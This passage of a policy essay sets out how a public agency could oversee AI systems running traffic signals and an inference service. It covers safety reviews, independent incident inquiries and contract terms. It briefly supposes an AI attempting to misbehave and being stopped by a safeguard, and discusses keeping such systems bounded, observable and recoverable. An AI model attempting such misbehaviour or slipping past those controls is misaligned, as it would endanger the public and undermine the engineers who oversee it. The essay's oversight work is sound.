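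In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thinks that completing everything on OpenAI's list still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wants an attempt to misbehave to count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. An agency should adopt that rule, because a blocked attempt shows what the AI would do if the safeguard failed.

OpenAI's September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model. By November 18, the company also required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and from there to customers, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). An agency can't learn from such a review whether the model is safe in the agency's control room. OpenAI can also cut a training run off from the internet, but a signal AI has to reach the cabinets to work. Thapa and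 colleagues point out that infrastructure operators have to keep the service running and get few opportunities to test.

They suggest judging the whole arrangement, not just the model. It should remain bounded, observable, auditable and recoverable even when information is incomplete and staff are under pressure. The signal region could probably meet this standard. Its AI sends only one kind of command, so engineers can test the worst timings it could send and confirm that the cabinets' limits hold. The inference service would have to rely much more on people checking its work, because nobody can list every harmful answer a general-purpose model might give.

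If the AI's own behaviour caused the failure, the agency should ask for more than a clean trial. Engineers should reproduce the behaviour with the saved model, then stop it by removing the suspected cause. They should confirm the repair with new tests that the supplier hasn't seen. If they can't reproduce the behaviour, they don't know whether they have fixed it, and the AI should be limited to giving advice.

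The agency will have to write these conditions into its contract. On December 1, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported a proposal from OpenAI's leaders that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a capability threshold. The leaders did not specify how this would be enforced or what governments would do.

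### The inquiry

An inquiry should begin while the service is still recovering, before people forget details or contractors replace equipment. Neither the agency's head of operations nor the supplier should run it, because either may be at fault.

Companies' own reports are still useful. AWS commits to publishing a summary after major failures and keeping it available for at least five years. Each summary covers the extent of the failure, its contributing factors and the company's remedies. Without such a summary, an outsider would have struggled to work out how two copies of one program deleted DynamoDB's address. But AWS decides what to include, and readers can't check the summary against the logs.

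The US National Transportation Safety Board is a better model. It investigates transport accidents independently, can demand records, and uses companies' technical knowledge while reaching its own conclusions. Courts can't admit its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which may make witnesses more candid. The board wouldn't investigate a failure at the inference service, so the agency should choose an investigator in advance, such as an inspector general supported by engineers from another region.

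The investigator needs the logs, the saved model, the records of recent changes, the contracts and the control room's messages, and must be able to interview staff privately. The supplier's contract should give the investigator copies of the supplier's records, to avoid a dispute like the one over the air-traffic network's logs. The investigator should be able to rerun the model on machines that the supplier doesn't control. The supplier can ask for its trade secrets to be left out of the published report, but shouldn't be able to withhold them from the investigator.

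The agency could publish the basic facts within 30 days and a full report within a year. The full report should set out the timeline, the harm to the public, the likely causes and how certain each one is, and the evidence that justified each stage of the AI's return. The agency can withhold details of a security flaw until other users have a fix. If the inquiry finds a different cause from the one engineers fixed, the AI should go back to advising until they have fixed the new one too.
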